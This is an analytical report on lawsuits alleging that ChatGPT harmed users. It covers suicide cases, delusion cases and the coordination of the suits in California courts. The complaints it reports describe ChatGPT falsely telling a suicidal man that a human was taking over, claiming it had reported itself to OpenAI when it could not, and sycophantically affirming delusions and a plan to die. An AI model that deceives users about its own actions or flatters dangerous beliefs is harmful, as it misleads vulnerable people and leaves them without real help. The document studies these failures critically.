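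On 4 July ChatGPT wrote that it was "letting a human take over from here". When Zane asked whether it could do that, it said that it couldn't and that the message appeared automatically. On the night of his death, he and ChatGPT exchanged messages for more than four hours. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told him five times that it loved him and mentioned a suicide hotline once. When Zane raised his younger brother's graduation as a reason to stay alive, it wrote that missing the event would just be a matter of timing. Near the end, it falsely told him five times that a human was taking over.

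That message may do OpenAI more damage than the flattery, because it led a suicidal user to expect help when none was coming. The lawyers call it a broken pop-up, but they rely on ChatGPT's own explanation of how it works, which may be made up. If OpenAI wrote the message and connected it to nothing, the defect is obvious. If the model made the message up, the family will have to show that OpenAI should have caught the problem. OpenAI's records should show which happened.

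### The Brooks complaint

Allan Brooks ran a recruiting business and had used ChatGPT since 2023 for emails and recipes. In May 2025, according to Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* in his case, he asked it to explain pi in simple terms. When he said that existing mathematics seemed like "a 2D approach to a 4D world", ChatGPT called the remark "incredibly insightful". Within a week it was urging him to buy a subscription so that they could work "almost like lab partners". Together they produced a theory in which numbers emerge over time. ChatGPT named it "chronoarithmics" and told him that the theory could break the encryption that protects global payments.

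Over four weeks, Brooks asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and each time it assured him that it was. When he asked whether he sounded delusional, it answered "Not even remotely crazy." He spent over 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days, an average of more than 14 hours a day, and forgot to eat. With its help, he wrote to warn the US National Security Agency and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. When nobody replied, ChatGPT told him that surveillance by a security agency was "now probable".

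He stopped believing the delusion after asking Google's Gemini, which put the chance that his discoveries were real at "approaching 0%". His lawyers can use this to argue that a safer chatbot was possible, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Gemini received a fresh description, without weeks of earlier agreement in the conversation, and the Gavalas family alleges that Gemini sustained a delusion in another case. A better test would give both chatbots the full conversation and compare their next answers.

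Brooks then asked ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI. It claimed to have done so, although it had no way to. It also apologized for reinforcing a false story and wrote that it "didn't break it when I should have". In the complaint, his lawyers present this as an acknowledgment of manipulation. The apology is poor evidence, because their main point is that ChatGPT agreed with whatever Brooks believed, and by then he believed that it had deceived him. An email from an OpenAI support agent, who wrote that his experience "highlights a critical failure in the safeguards", is much more useful to him.

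Brooks can't rely on the withdrawn April update, because these conversations came later. His best evidence of a defect comes from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. Adler ran OpenAI's own classifiers, programs that label kinds of behavior, on more than 200 ChatGPT messages from one conversation. The classifiers flagged 83% of the messages for excessive validation, 86% for unwavering agreement and 91% for telling Brooks that he was special.

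Adler noted that the rate varied by conversation, and the complaint includes no figures for ordinary chats. If the same software flags half of ChatGPT's replies to someone planning a vacation, 83% is less striking. Still, whatever the normal rate is, the results suggest that OpenAI had the means to notice a conversation like this one, which supports the claim that it could have intervened.

### The design features compared

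The two complaints blame the same five features, in nearly identical wording. Most have a rough equivalent in the social-media suits.

| ChatGPT feature | Social-media equivalent | Alleged role in *Shamblin* | Alleged role in *Brooks* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory of earlier chats | Algorithms that choose posts from a user's past behavior | Stored personal details made ChatGPT seem to understand him better than people did | ChatGPT used his interests in math and physics to hold his attention |
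| Human-like manner | None | Slang, a nickname and declarations of love made it a friend | It acted as a research partner who shared his discovery |
| Sycophancy | Likes and other social rewards | It praised him for avoiding his family | It praised his theory and dismissed his doubts |
| Prompts to continue | Endless scrolling and autoplay | It kept inviting him to talk after he mentioned suicide | It ended answers with offers and new questions |
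| Constant availability | Notifications at night | It promised always to be there, and stayed for hours on his last night | It answered him for more than 14 hours a day |

The equivalents are weakest for the most serious claims. A notification interrupts a teenager who has put her phone down, whereas ChatGPT mostly waits for the user to write. Being available at night isn't much of a defect by itself, since crisis hotlines are also available at night. The lawyers therefore need to show that the features worked together, and that memory and flattery gave people a reason to stay while nothing in the product prompted them to stop.

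The features also differ in how well they avoid the free-speech objection. A court can discuss memory, or a limit on very long sessions, without judging any particular sentence, but it can't do that with sycophancy, which exists only in what ChatGPT writes. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, fairly describes the plaintiffs as applying familiar injury law to harm from dangerous conversations. The lawyers keep calling the conversations a design problem because they are applying that law to speech.

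Both complaints wrongly define memory as a model's tendency to "recall and reproduce specific training data". That is usually called memorization, and it matters mostly in copyright disputes. The memory feature that affected Shamblin and Brooks stores facts about a user and brings them into later chats. The complaints later describe this feature correctly, so the mistake probably won't hurt the claim, but OpenAI's experts will notice it.

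Other errors show how much the suits share. The Brooks complaint blames ChatGPT for "loss of her job and apartment", which sounds like Madden's case. It also states that OpenAI's conduct caused "fatal injury" in California, although Brooks is alive and lives in Canada. The Brooks and Madden complaints both quote a promise to be there with the "same voice, same stillness", so a reader can't tell which plaintiff's chat it came from, if either. Lawyers can correct these errors, but each plaintiff will eventually have to prove an individual case, and copied paragraphs make it harder to start doing so.

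### Rushed testing and weaker rules

The social-media plaintiffs argued that companies knew their products were dangerous and put growth first. The OpenAI suits make the same accusation, mostly about the launch of GPT-4o. Like the Adams estate, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI rushed safety testing to launch before Google. The Shamblin complaint quotes an employee who said the company had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

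Haugen's leak gave Bergman Facebook's own research before he filed his first social-media suit. Against OpenAI, his firm relies mainly on press reports and public statements, some of which concern other dangers. The team that called the testing "squeezed" evaluates catastrophic risks, according to the complaint. Jan Leike, who resigned and criticized OpenAI's safety culture, helped lead work on preventing AI from causing catastrophic harm to humanity. Neither the team's comment nor Leike's criticism shows that another month of testing would have revealed a danger to someone like Zane Shamblin. Shamblin died 14 months after GPT-4o launched, and OpenAI had updated the model repeatedly by then.

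The lawyers' argument about the kind of testing is stronger. They infer from a document OpenAI published with GPT-5 that the company had tested GPT-4o by scoring its answers to single harmful questions. GPT-4o scored 100% on refusing to give instructions for self-harm. But Shamblin and Brooks had conversations lasting hours or weeks, and OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can "degrade" in long exchanges. Single-question tests would miss that failure however much time the testers had.

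Like the Raines, the Shamblins allege that OpenAI relaxed its rules on suicide before launching GPT-4o. According to their complaint, five days before the launch OpenAI replaced a rule requiring outright refusal with instructions to give suicidal users space "to feel heard and understood" and not to leave the conversation. They say that in February 2025 OpenAI also took self-harm off the list of prohibited subjects and told ChatGPT to "take extra care" instead. The lawyers argue that OpenAI chose engagement over safety. The dates are consistent with that, but also with a sincere belief that it is safer to keep such people talking. Internal messages about why OpenAI made the changes would be stronger evidence of its motive than the changes themselves.

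Failure to warn carries over almost unchanged. A plaintiff normally has to show that a warning would have made a difference, which defendants often dispute because many people ignore warnings. Brooks has unusually good evidence on this point because he asked for a warning more than 50 times. The Shamblins argue that Zane would have understood a warning because he was a computer science student, but OpenAI can reply that he therefore already knew ChatGPT was a program.

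### Adults, chat logs and promises of help

Representing adults is a problem for the lawyers because adults can't cancel their agreements with OpenAI as a minor might. According to the complaints, OpenAI's terms require private arbitration and limit its liability to what the user paid or $100, whichever is more. The lawyers argue that users don't really consent, because the sign-up page has a large black "Continue" button below a faint line about the terms. But they describe the page as it looked in October 2025, and both men were already using ChatGPT in 2023. Zane's parents also argue that they never agreed to any terms themselves.

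The complaints also had to drop some of the argument about young brains. The complaint for Shamblin says the design is especially dangerous for teenagers and young adults, who crave connection and struggle with impulse control. The matching sentence in the complaint for Brooks, who is 48, says only that the design "is particularly dangerous for users". A jury may expect a middle-aged businessman to be more skeptical than a child. Brooks's many requests for a reality check are the best answer to that, because they show that he was skeptical and that ChatGPT overcame his doubts.

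These cases are easier to investigate than the social-media ones because a chat log gives the time and wording of every message, while a teenager's feed leaves little record of how each post affected her. Zane's mother reset his password to get his log, and the family attached his entire final conversation to the complaint. Deseret News (2025) reports that CNN reviewed 70 pages of messages from his last hours and several thousand more from earlier months. Publishing the complete transcript is a good answer to OpenAI's accusation of selective quotation in *Raine*, at least for that night.

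The chat logs have limits as evidence. Social Media Victims Law Center says Lacey had deleted most of his chats. A full log can also help the defense, since people tell a chatbot about old illnesses, family quarrels and other websites. Zane wrote that he was using "ai" from 11 a.m. to 3 a.m., and the complaint refers to AI products in general "like, and including, ChatGPT". OpenAI will want to know which other products he used and how they responded to him.

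Three of the suits, those over Shamblin, Brooks and Enneking, allege that ChatGPT falsely promised human help, an allegation with no real counterpart in the social-media cases. According to the Enneking complaint, he asked what would make OpenAI's reviewers alert the authorities, and ChatGPT answered that this was rare and usually required imminent, specific plans. He then gave it specific plans and waited for hours, but nobody came. The misrepresentation claims against Meta failed because there was no such reliance on the company's promises. Yet none of the seven suits lists misrepresentation as a separate claim, and they allege fraud only under the Unfair Competition Law, which offers no damages. The lawyers may have avoided a separate claim because fraud usually requires someone who knew that the statement was false, and it is unclear who that would be when a model writes it.

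### The criminal laws in the death suits

All four death suits accuse OpenAI of breaking California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Shamblin's transcript fits the statute best, because ChatGPT responded to his stated plan with praise and repeatedly asked whether he was ready. Ceccanti's case fits it badly, because the lawyers' summaries describe ChatGPT feeding his delusions but don't mention it encouraging him to die.

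The lawyers in *Shamblin* added a claim of involuntary manslaughter, probably because it is difficult to show that OpenAI acted "deliberately". Involuntary manslaughter requires serious carelessness but not an intention to kill. Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* describes the parents as the first plaintiffs to accuse the company and Altman of that crime. The claim avoids the problem of intent, but manslaughter is the killing of one person by another, and OpenAI will argue that Zane's death was his own act.

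### Can ChatGPT harm people with no earlier illness?

The claim that attracted much of the attention, that ChatGPT can make a healthy person ill, doesn't fit all seven users. Zane told his parents in August 2023, before his first chat, that he had considered suicide in high school. He also told ChatGPT about depression in those years, and a doctor prescribed him antidepressants in December 2024. Enneking turned to ChatGPT to cope with existing anxiety and suicidal thoughts. Their families can argue that ChatGPT made an existing condition much worse, while Brooks and Irwin make the stronger claim that it made them ill when they had been healthy.

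Irwin's illness is the more serious. Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* in his case describes a cybersecurity worker with no psychiatric history who became convinced in spring 2025 that he had discovered faster-than-light travel. He went to hospital in late May with mania and psychosis. On 18 June a psychiatrist diagnosed "Brief Psychotic Disorder, likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions". The psychiatrist formed this opinion before any lawsuit, and a civil case requires only that a cause be likely.

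Parts of the record also help the defense. Irwin relapsed in June and July, but brief psychotic disorder by definition lasts less than a month. The complaint says he spent 63 days in hospital, although the dates it lists add up to fewer than 60. It also says he was away from ChatGPT for about two months during his treatment, so he may have relapsed without using it. A note that ChatGPT saved about him mentions a painful breakup and "deep depression". OpenAI's experts could argue that he was developing a mood disorder and would have developed it without ChatGPT.

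They could also argue that the heavy use was a symptom of mania. Irwin normally sent 10 to 20 messages a day. He sent 467 on 18 and 19 May, when he hadn't slept for days, and 1,460 on 21 and 22 May. People in a manic state often sleep very little and talk or write constantly. Mania may have driven him to the chatbot, the chatbot may have kept him awake and made him manic, or each may have made the other worse. The earlier logs are more informative. If ChatGPT was calling his theories groundbreaking in April, while he was sleeping and working normally, that would support his account.

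Brooks has the cleaner history, with no diagnosis before May 2025, and he recovered his judgment once he had reason to doubt ChatGPT. But his complaint's account of events mentions no diagnosis afterwards either. The psychiatrist Ragy Girgis counts only complete conviction as a delusion, and by that standard Brooks may never have been deluded, because he asked for proof 50 times. He could have believed a persistent and confident source of false information. That would make him a more sympathetic witness but might weaken his case, because product liability generally covers injury to people and damage to property, not lost income or reputation alone. He therefore has good reason to describe his experience as a mental illness.

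The complaints' own summary of the science doesn't help these two men much. According to that summary, harm is most pronounced in people already at risk, including autistic people, and Irwin is autistic. The law doesn't excuse a defendant because a victim was unusually vulnerable, but Irwin's record contains only the claim that he had no earlier illness, which is narrower than a claim that he had no earlier vulnerability.

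### What the research shows about causation

The lawyers' biological explanation is *aberrant salience*. In people who are developing psychosis, the brain seems to treat trivial things, such as a stranger's glance, as very important. A delusion can begin as an attempt to explain why everything feels significant. The complaints connect this with disturbed signaling by dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, and allege that chatbots amplify it. This is plausible, since a program that calls every idea a breakthrough could make trivial ideas feel important. But the salience studies the complaints cite are about people with schizophrenia or at risk of psychosis. None of the titles mentions a chatbot, and one paper dates from 2012, ten years before ChatGPT.

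Some of the chatbot studies in the footnotes even seem to suggest the opposite of what the complaints claim, and an expert witness would need much better support. The complaints say that recent research links chatbots to psychosis-like experiences, but they cite a review of how well chatbots relieve depression and anxiety. Their source on the dangers of a human-like manner is a pilot study that used a chatbot to reduce the psychological burden on young cancer patients.

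The complaints also quote *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) but wrongly credit it to OpenAI. Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon wrote the paper, which reports two experiments with 1,604 people. Those who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they trusted the model more. The researchers assigned people to the flattering model at random, so the results are good evidence that flattery can strengthen a belief. This supports one step of Brooks's argument, but the experiments didn't test whether stronger beliefs turn into illness.

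OpenAI did take part in a longer experiment with researchers at MIT. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Fang and colleagues followed 981 people for four weeks, assigning them at random to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers didn't assign how much each person used it, so lonely people may have chosen to use it more.

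Most of the evidence on psychosis comes from individual cases. Hamilton Morrin and colleagues reviewed it in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in March 2026. They concluded that chatbots may validate or amplify delusions in people who are already vulnerable, but that it is unclear whether chatbots can start psychosis in anyone else. Case reports can't settle this because they leave out users who had similar conversations and stayed well.

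OpenAI's own figures don't settle whether ChatGPT causes users' distress either, because they count users in distress whatever the cause. In the Brooks complaint, Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project report OpenAI's figures that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show signs of a crisis such as mania or psychosis, and that 0.15%, or 1.2 million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. If 25 in every 100,000 people developed psychosis for the first time in a given year, a group of 800 million would include 200,000 new cases a year even if chatbots were harmless.

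The figures are better evidence of what OpenAI knew. If OpenAI knew that a million people a week discuss suicide with ChatGPT, it can't easily call such conversations unforeseeable. But it published the figures on 27 October 2025, after the events in all seven suits, so the lawyers will have to find out when it first produced them.

Even better research on groups of users could not establish whether ChatGPT caused a particular plaintiff's illness. If a study found that 20 of every 100,000 light users developed psychosis in a year, compared with 30 of every 100,000 otherwise similar heavy users, it would show that heavy use causes some cases. But about 20 of those 30 heavy users would have become ill anyway, so the chance that ChatGPT caused any particular case would be one in three. A plaintiff has to show that ChatGPT more likely than not caused the illness. If 50 of every 100,000 heavy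 users developed psychosis instead of 30, the chance would be three in five.

Individual evidence can change those odds. A plaintiff's case is stronger if the false belief appeared first in ChatGPT's messages, if relatives have no history of psychosis, and if the person recovered after they stopped using ChatGPT. Brooks can point to ChatGPT's part in inventing his theory and to how quickly he abandoned it. Irwin has a doctor's opinion and a detailed log, but his lawyers will have to explain his relapses. Statistics about psychosis are mostly irrelevant to the suicide cases, where a jury would consider what ChatGPT wrote to a person who had announced a plan and whether he might have lived if it had answered differently.

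### OpenAI's response

OpenAI expressed its "deepest sympathies to the Shamblin family" in a statement to CBS News, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Parents Sue ChatGPT After Son's Suicide*. The company said it trains ChatGPT to recognize and respond to signs of distress. The Shamblins' complaint does not contradict this, because it is about what ChatGPT did after it recognized the signs.

Irwin's mother wrote to OpenAI in July 2025, the day after The Wall Street Journal covered her son's story, and asked for help with the cost of his treatment. The Irwin complaint alleges that OpenAI was interested only in studying him to improve its models, and that the discussions dragged on for six weeks while he was in psychiatric care. This is her account of a private negotiation. If OpenAI did ask to study the case, a jury could see the request as indifference to a patient or as an attempt to understand a failure.

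OpenAI's answer in *Raine* suggests how it will defend the other suits. It can point to Zane's earlier suicidal thoughts, his worries about work, the other AI products he used, and the terms that adult users accepted. Its defense is weaker against the claim that ChatGPT falsely promised human help. Earlier illness doesn't explain those promises, and a user who waits for help because ChatGPT promised it is hardly misusing the product.

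## DeCruise v. OpenAI: the "AI Injury Attorneys" and the count of eleven

SMVLC, TJLP and Edelson had between them filed the first nine ChatGPT suits in California's state courts. In January 2026 a family firm from San Diego, which advertised its lawyers as "AI injury attorneys", sued for Darian DeCruise, the Morehouse College student. Press reports in February called his case the eleventh of its kind. That count is reasonable, but a judge's order from the same month lists twelve cases, and one legal publication counted thirteen and another ten.

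### What DeCruise alleges

DeCruise sued in San Diego, although he was a student in Georgia. He must have filed the case by 26 January, since the San Francisco court received notice of it that day, according to the Superior Court of California order on coordination. People usually date the case to February because that is when the press covered it.

The OECD's *Student Sues OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Triggers Psychosis*, an entry in an international database of AI incidents, outlines DeCruise's allegations. The OECD generated the text with AI, so it is weak evidence for any detail. According to the entry, GPT-4o convinced him that he was a prophet, and he became psychotic, went to hospital, and now has a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. His suit alleges that GPT-4o's design made him emotionally dependent on it and that it failed to recommend medical help.

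DeCruise's bipolar diagnosis will be central to the case. Bipolar disorder is a long-term illness that causes episodes of mania and usually also of depression. Someone in a manic episode may feel chosen for a great purpose, and some people develop religious delusions. The illness runs strongly in families and often begins in the late teens or twenties, when many people are at college, so OpenAI can argue that DeCruise would have become ill at about that age whatever software he used. The diagnosis alone doesn't show what caused his illness, whereas Jacob Irwin has a note from a psychiatrist who blamed chatbots for his psychosis.

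DeCruise could respond that ChatGPT set off his first episode, perhaps by keeping him awake, since lost sleep can trigger mania in people who are prone to it. His chat logs would show how late he was typing and whether he or ChatGPT first raised the idea that he was a prophet.

He could also concede that he would have become ill anyway and argue that ChatGPT made the episode longer and worse by treating his symptoms as a calling when he needed a doctor. He would probably recover less in damages, but the scientific case would be much easier to prove. His experts would have to show that earlier treatment would have helped him, not that a chatbot can cause bipolar disorder.

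Benjamin Schenk, one of DeCruise's lawyers, has said that OpenAI "engineered GPT-4o to simulate emotional intimacy, foster psychological dependency" and make it hard to tell a machine from a person. The word "engineered" is useful to a product-liability lawyer because it emphasizes decisions OpenAI made before DeCruise typed anything.

It also implies that OpenAI wanted its users to become dependent, which is much harder to prove. OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to feel natural to talk to, but it described the excessive flattery in the April 2025 update as an unintended result of rewarding answers that people liked. His design-defect claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI intended, but a request for punitive damages probably would.

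### The Schenk Law Firm and its label

Frederick Schenk opened the firm in February 2025 with his sister Lynn, a former member of Congress, and his son Benjamin. The announcement in Times of San Diego (2025) listed the firm's specialties as personal injury, civil rights, business, environmental and mass tort law, and did not mention AI. The firm sued OpenAI less than a year later.

The founders had experience with this kind of litigation, however. Frederick Schenk has been a California lawyer since 1979, according to the directory profile *About Frederick Schenk*, and spent about 40 years at another San Diego firm, where he litigated against asbestos manufacturers. In 2012 a federal judge put him on the committee of lawyers steering former football players' suits against the NFL over brain injuries. In 2023 Judge Kuhl appointed him to the equivalent committee in the California social-media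 cases. Like Matthew Bergman, he worked on asbestos cases first, then social media, then chatbots. The NFL cases may be just as relevant to DeCruise, because the players also had to link a familiar illness to a disputed cause.

Benjamin Schenk worked at the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates before he turned to law. MTMP, a conference for mass-tort lawyers, lists his main fields as catastrophic personal injury and wrongful death.

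The firm calls its lawyers "AI injury attorneys" and is investigating other mental-health claims about AI nationwide. Injury firms often name themselves after a kind of accident, as truck-accident lawyers do, so that people searching for help can find them. Everyone agrees that trucks injure people, but when the Schenks adopted their label, no jury had found that a chatbot had injured anybody. The State Bar of California doesn't certify AI injury as a specialty, either. By using the label, the firm treats the main disputed question in DeCruise's case as settled.

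A post by David Lizerbram, one of the firm's partners, does something similar. Lizerbram ran a San Diego business practice for more than 20 years before merging it into the Schenk firm in February 2026, as Daily Journal's *Schenk law firm merges with Lizerbram Law* (2026) reports. His post on Lizerbram Law's site, *AI-Induced Psychosis*, introduces the term under the heading "The Condition" and defines it as a break with reality "precipitated or deepened" by obsessive chatbot use. That wording gives the disputed claim that chatbots start psychosis the same weight as the better-supported claim that they worsen it. Under "The Legal Reality", the post says that technology companies have a legal duty in how they design their products, but California's courts have yet to decide whether product law covers chatbots.

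The "AI injury" label is broad enough to cover the firm's next known case against OpenAI, which concerns medical advice. In October 2026 the firm sued for the family of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer from Seattle who had epilepsy and died that February. The complaint alleges that GPT-4o gave Wan a schedule for coming off an anti-seizure drug and advised her not to tell her doctor. OpenAI called the death "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said ChatGPT was no substitute for medical care.

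Wan's case is closer to a complaint about bad medical advice, and involves no delusion or suicide. The link to the injury is easier to explain because stopping such a drug is a well-known cause of seizures. OpenAI can still point out that people with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly while taking their medication as prescribed.

### Gray v. OpenAI

Stephanie Gray sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in Los Angeles over her son Austin's suicide in November 2025. Courthouse News calls him Austin Gray, while Particle News, a news-summary service, calls him Austin Gordon and gives his age as 40. In the complaint, she alleges that ChatGPT changed from a source of information into a confidante and an "unlicensed therapist", and that it rewrote *Goodnight Moon*, the children's bedtime book, as a lullaby about suicide. Three days before his death, Austin told ChatGPT about a religious experience, and his mother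 alleges that the chatbot praised him for having the strength to end his life. OpenAI called the case a "very tragic situation" and said it was reviewing the allegations.

The dates make this an unusually strong case on what OpenAI knew. That last conversation took place around 30 October, two months after the Raines sued and three days after OpenAI published its figures on how many users discuss suicide. Gray can therefore cite those figures as evidence of OpenAI's knowledge, though they came too late to help the seven families and users who sued that November.

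Gray particularly blames GPT-4o, which OpenAI had withdrawn in August and then restored. Her lawyers can argue that OpenAI had a replacement, GPT-5, in service and still chose to bring back the riskier model. They would have to show that GPT-5 would have answered Austin differently, which they can test by giving it the same conversations.

She also wants a court to order safeguards across OpenAI's products, "especially ChatGPT model 4o". OpenAI retired that model from ChatGPT a few weeks after she sued, so an order would now mainly affect its successors.

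### Jacquez v. OpenAI

John Jacquez, a 34-year-old from the San Francisco Bay Area, developed schizoaffective disorder before he used ChatGPT. The disorder, which combines psychotic symptoms with episodes of mania or depression, followed a brain injury more than a decade ago, and he had been in hospital three times by 2019. Dupré, in *Man Who Had Managed Mental Illness Effectively for Years Says ChatGPT Sent...*, reports that he then found treatment that worked and lived with his family, running a plant nursery with his father and looking after his sister's children. "From 2019 to 2024, I was fine," he told her.

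Jacquez had used ChatGPT like a search engine without trouble. After GPT-4o came out, he says, it began to respond more like a friend. In September 2024 he asked it about a "mathematical cosmology" he thought he had discovered while working on a book about religion. ChatGPT's replies were enthusiastic, though his family doubted the idea. He went to hospital that month and kept using ChatGPT afterwards.

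In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations. Within a day, according to transcripts in the lawsuit, ChatGPT was telling Jacquez that it was a conscious being named Amari and that his cosmology had brought it to life. It called him a prophet. He stopped sleeping, injured himself, threatened suicide and became aggressive towards his relatives, who involved the police. He then spent about four weeks in hospital and intensive outpatient care.

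Jacquez's best evidence dates from after that treatment. On 17 May 2025 he told ChatGPT that he had seen the Virgin Mary while in hospital and short of sleep. ChatGPT replied, "That vision was not hallucination — it was revelation," although both circumstances would make almost anyone suspect a hallucination. The exchange came after the April rollback, so it also helps show that the version OpenAI kept in service was dangerous.

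When OpenAI briefly replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, Jacquez noticed that the new model treated him differently, and he began to doubt his beliefs. This is a better comparison than Allan Brooks's question to Gemini because the user and the company's product stayed the same, and the main change was the model. It still isn't a clean experiment, because Jacquez was also reading news reports about people with similar experiences, and he later sought help from the Human Line Project, an advocacy group that runs a support group for people who have had AI-related delusions.

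The weakest claim is probably failure to warn. Jacquez says he would never have used ChatGPT if he had known it could sustain false ideas and invented personas. OpenAI will reply that his first hospital stay was a stronger warning than any label, and that he still went back to ChatGPT. His lawyers can answer that he was ill by then, and that a warning has to reach people while they are well enough to act on it.

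Jacquez's long history of illness is less of a problem for his case than it looks. In John Torous's terms, ChatGPT was an amplifier for Jacquez and eventually became the object of his delusion. Jacquez can use five stable years as a baseline, whereas DeCruise has to show what would have happened without ChatGPT when he has no adult medical history for comparison. But OpenAI's experts will stress that schizoaffective disorder can return after years of stability without any obvious cause.

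ChatGPT allegedly led both men to believe that they were prophets. Plaintiffs' lawyers can argue that this points to a fault in the product, because two strangers are unlikely to have prompted the same response by chance. But the coincidence may be less surprising than it seems, because Jacquez was writing a book about religion, and believing that one is a prophet was a common delusion long before computers. A fairer test would be to check how GPT-4o answered a large sample of users who mentioned God, including those who stayed well.

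### Which cases make eleven

Judging from court records, the eleven suits are most likely *Raine*, the seven filed on 6 November 2025, First County Bank's suit over the killing of Suzanne Adams, *Gray*, and *DeCruise*.

The dates support this list. The San Francisco court received notice of both *Gray* and *DeCruise* on 26 January, the same day The Recorder, a California legal newspaper, reported that new lawsuits had brought the total to 11. The court received notice of *Jacquez* on 29 January, which would have raised the count in the court file from 11 to 12, so the number was out of date when Mashable repeated it in February.

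Murphy heard the request to coordinate the cases on 30 January and signed his order on 3 February. The petition from SMVLC, TJLP and Lanier had covered eight cases, and he added First County Bank, *DeCruise*, *Gray* and *Jacquez*, for a total of twelve. He left out a thirteenth, brought by Taylor Rose Knowlton. The petitioners had emailed the court a spreadsheet that listed it before the hearing, but Murphy had no evidence that anyone had given the formal notice that California's rules require. He wrote that the parties could raise the case with the judge who would take over the proceeding.

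Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported on 2 February that Murphy had coordinated 13 cases at the Friday hearing. The written order came out a day after the article. Knowlton's case probably explains the number, since adding it to the twelve makes thirteen, so the reporter may have been working from the petitioners' list.

The total of ten is harder to explain. Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) reported on 12 March that the state's Judicial Council had agreed to coordinate an "initial batch" of ten. Ten is also the number left when Edelson's two cases, whose plaintiffs had opposed coordination, are taken out of the twelve. This may be a coincidence, because Murphy had already included those two cases over the plaintiffs' objection.

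The lawyers' petition of November 2025 counts the cases inconsistently. It describes the Shamblin suit and "five more cases", which makes six, but the next paragraph gives the correct total of seven. The petition also dates the Raine suit to August 2026, nine months after the petition itself.

### The suit from Soelberg's side

None of these totals seems to include a second suit over the deaths in Greenwich, Connecticut. Hagens Berman, a large plaintiffs' firm, announced it on 5 January 2026, three weeks before the San Francisco court heard about DeCruise. *AI Reporter* (2026), a newsletter from the corporate law firm Benesch, describes a wrongful death claim alleging that GPT-4o intensified a man's delusions about brain implants and assassination plots. The newsletter treats this claim as separate from the earlier suit by the victim's estate, which Fortune (2025) called the first wrongful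 death case over a chatbot to target Microsoft.

In its announcement, Hagens Berman (2026) blames the combination of memory, which let ChatGPT store and build on Stein-Erik Soelberg's ideas, and sycophancy, which made it agree with them. This theory is more precise than a general complaint about flattery. With memory, a flattering chatbot could treat an earlier delusion as established fact instead of starting again every day. The firm also quotes a passage about Soelberg that ends, "we tried to measure him with the wrong ruler."

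The suit seeks damages on behalf of a man who killed his mother, and many jurors will dislike that. But both estates would recover more if the jury decided that ChatGPT drove Soelberg to the killing, and less if it put most of the blame on him.

This appears to be the federal case that a judge allowed to continue in April 2026. If so, Murphy could not have included it, because California's coordination procedure applies only to cases in the state's courts. A reporter who also counted federal suits would have counted *DeCruise* as at least the twelfth.

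### How the total depends on the rule

Murphy's twelve, Knowlton's case and the Soelberg suit make fourteen. The table starts from those fourteen and applies different rules, treating Knowlton's as a state case because the petitioners wanted it in a state proceeding.

| Rule for inclusion | Suits left out | Total | Published count that it matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of the suits | None | 14 | None |
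| State courts only | Soelberg | 13 | Daily Journal |
| State courts, with proper notice to Murphy | Soelberg, Knowlton | 12 | The order of 3 February |
| State courts, with notice by 26 January | Soelberg, Knowlton, Jacquez | 11 | The Recorder and Mashable |
| Murphy's twelve, with the user as the victim | Soelberg, Knowlton, First County Bank | 11 | The same number, but a different list |
| Murphy's twelve, with mental harm and no death | Soelberg, Knowlton and the seven suits over deaths | 5 | None |

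"Mental harm" is the loosest of these rules. Almost every suit qualifies if the term includes suicide, but only Brooks, Irwin, Madden, DeCruise and Jacquez do if it means delusions or psychosis in someone who survived. On that narrower reading, fewer than half of the cases fit the "AI psychosis" headlines. By the autumn, a count of all suits against OpenAI would have been even less informative, because the thirteen new complaints that Bernard and Hendrix describe from one week in October include a proposed class action over the collection of children's data.

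The user-as-victim rule also gives eleven, because it removes Suzanne Adams, who allegedly never used ChatGPT, and keeps Jacquez. The number alone doesn't show which of the two lists a reporter had in mind. The list with Adams is more likely, since The Recorder published its total three days before the court had notice of *Jacquez*.

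## The coordinated proceeding: who leads the cases against OpenAI

In February 2026, Judge Murphy granted a petition that SMVLC, TJLP and The Lanier Law Firm had filed on 14 November 2025, eight days after they sued for the seven users. They wanted one judge to hear those seven suits and *Raine*, Edelson's case. A court-appointed team of lawyers now runs the plaintiffs' side of the resulting proceeding, JCCP 5431. No known ruling has yet decided whether any plaintiff has a valid claim.

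### The petition of 14 November 2025

The lawyers asked the court to treat the eight cases as complex, which in California means that they need unusually close management by a judge. This was easy to show, because the state's rules presume that mass torts qualify. Coordination has a longer test. Under sections 404 and 404.1 of the Code of Civil Procedure, a court asks whether having one judge hear all the cases "will promote the ends of justice", and it weighs:

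- whether the questions the cases share are more important than those they don't
- the convenience of the parties, witnesses and lawyers
- how far each case has progressed, and the work its lawyers have already done
- the efficient use of the courts, and how busy they are
- the risk of duplicate or inconsistent rulings
- whether the cases would probably settle without more litigation if they stayed apart.

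California's appeals courts have applied this test generously. The petitioners relied most on *McGhan Medical Corp. v. Superior Court* (1992), which concerned about 600 suits over breast implants. The trial court had refused to coordinate them because they involved different manufacturers, designs, warnings and injuries, and some also named doctors as defendants. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that coordination would still help the lawyers prepare for trial and that the judge could separate any unusual case later. By comparison, eight suits over one company's chatbot were an easy case for coordination.

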